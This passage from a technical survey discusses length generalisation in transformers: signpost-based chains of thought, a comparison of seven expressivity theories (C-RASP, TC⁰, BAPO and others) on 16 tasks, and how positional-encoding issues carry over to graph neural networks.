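The difficulty comes from two operations, copying arbitrary strings and finding the most recent value of something that has changed several times. Kraus and colleagues solve the first by labelling each position with a unique token, called a signpost, so the number of signposts grows with the input. For the second, the network records the old and new values at each change, so it can recover the current value by comparing counts. With both methods, the idealised learner can learn to simulate any program at longer lengths.

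The format of the chain of thought matters even for parity, which lies inside TC⁰. Their chain of thought alternates the words "even" and "odd", starting with "even", and stops when it has one more word than the input has 1s. For the input 1101, it is "even, odd, even, odd", and the last word is the answer. The network only has to compare two counts and alternate two words.

The experiments trained transformers with 25 million weights on inputs up to length 30. On parity, this format generalised well up to length 60, while a simpler chain of thought failed. On a task that tracks the order of five objects as they are rearranged, signposts alone worked up to about 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes improved this further. These results come from the best three training runs for each format, selected on data that included longer inputs, so a typical run may do worse.

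Wei (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization*, applies the limit to nested expressions of any depth, such as logical formulas. Evaluating these expressions is outside TC⁰ under a standard assumption. Wei concludes that transformers cannot learn to evaluate them, but this holds only if learning means guaranteed generalisation and the alphabet is fixed.

### Seven theories on the same tasks

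C-RASP is one of several theories about which tasks are easy for transformers. Altabaa and colleagues collected the predictions of seven theories for 19 tasks and filled gaps with their own proofs. They tested length generalisation, learning at a fixed size, and pretrained language models.

In the length generalisation experiments, networks were trained on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested on inputs of size up to 256. Three network sizes and nine kinds of positional encoding gave 27 configurations, each trained five times. A task counted as easy if at least one of these 135 networks scored above 90 per cent at every test size, on a scale where 0 is chance. Sixteen tasks allowed a comparison with the theories.

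| Theory | How it models a transformer or a task | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | attention counts earlier positions | 13 of 16 |
| Star-free | attention selects one earlier position | 10 of 16 |
| AC⁰ | circuits of fixed depth that cannot count | 8 of 16 |
| TC⁰ | circuits of fixed depth that can count | 8 of 16 |
| MPC | positions exchange messages and compute without limit | 8 of 16 |
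| BAPO | little information passes from earlier to later positions | 8 of 16 |
| Sensitivity | number of bits that change the answer | 5 of 6 |

Ten of the 16 tasks were hard, so always predicting failure would also score 10. Among the theories that cover all 16 tasks, only C-RASP scores higher. Part of its lead is fragile, however, because only one of the 135 networks learned to check brackets nested to any depth, which C-RASP correctly predicted transformers can do.

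Three predictions based on C-RASP were wrong. Two of them were about brackets with a limit on the nesting depth, a task that every applicable theory predicted would be easy. A six-line program by Yang and colleagues solves it for one type of bracket and a depth of four, by checking that opening brackets at no point outnumber closing ones by more than four. Transformers learned the task at every fixed size, but none generalised up to size 256. So a transformer may not learn a program that works at every length, even when a short one exists.

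The remaining error is on the simplest induction task, in which the network has to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and return the token that followed it. C-RASP rates this task as hard because its attention cannot depend on matching content, but five of the 27 configurations generalised. The comparison used the basic version of C-RASP, and the extended version of Huang and colleagues can express some forms of the task. Star-free, AC⁰ and BAPO wrongly rated majority as hard because they assume that attention selects a few positions. The trained transformers averaged over all positions and generalised.

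A theory can also make a correct prediction for the wrong reason. Several theories rate parity as hard because their model cannot express it, but the transformers could not even fit short strings. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that theory needs to explain which of the expressible solutions training finds.

All seven theories describe a single pass through the network. When pretrained language models had to answer without reasoning first, they reliably solved only two kinds of task. With reasoning, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to size 128.

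### What carries over to graphs

Positional encodings, which have no direct equivalent in message passing, strongly affected which tasks generalised, and no single kind was best. Relative encodings, which mark the distance between tokens, worked for the induction task, but only networks without any encoding handled brackets nested to unlimited depth. *Distance generalization in transformers* (2026) notes that rotary encodings, a popular kind, generalise poorly to longer inputs, and that earlier researchers preferred to use no encoding.

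A partial remedy for sequences, used by Huang and colleagues, is to place each short training string at a random starting position, so that training also adjusts the encodings of later positions. But the nodes of a graph have no natural order to shift, and the values of Laplacian encodings change with the size of the graph. For example, the Laplacian's smallest non-zero eigenvalue is 1 for a ring of 6 nodes and about 0.011 for a ring of 60.

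Sequences also grow more simply than graphs. In a standard causal transformer, adding tokens at the end leaves earlier outputs unchanged, so the first 50 positions of a long string still form an input of a length seen in training. Adding one node to a graph can change the surroundings of many existing nodes, as it did for all four nodes in the earlier 2-pattern example.

The length of a sequence is a single number, but doubling the number of nodes in a graph can preserve its average degree, its density or neither. A training length that is long enough for a task on strings therefore can't be converted directly into a number of nodes.

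Writing a graph as a sequence doesn't avoid these problems. Transformers that Altabaa and colleagues trained on such sequences failed to learn to tell whether a path joins two nodes, even on graphs with only 8 nodes. A message-passing network had learned a similar task almost perfectly on graphs of that size. The transformers also failed at first to learn to tell whether a given edge was present, which needs only a lookup. They learned this when training included an answer for every edge instead of a single answer at the end.
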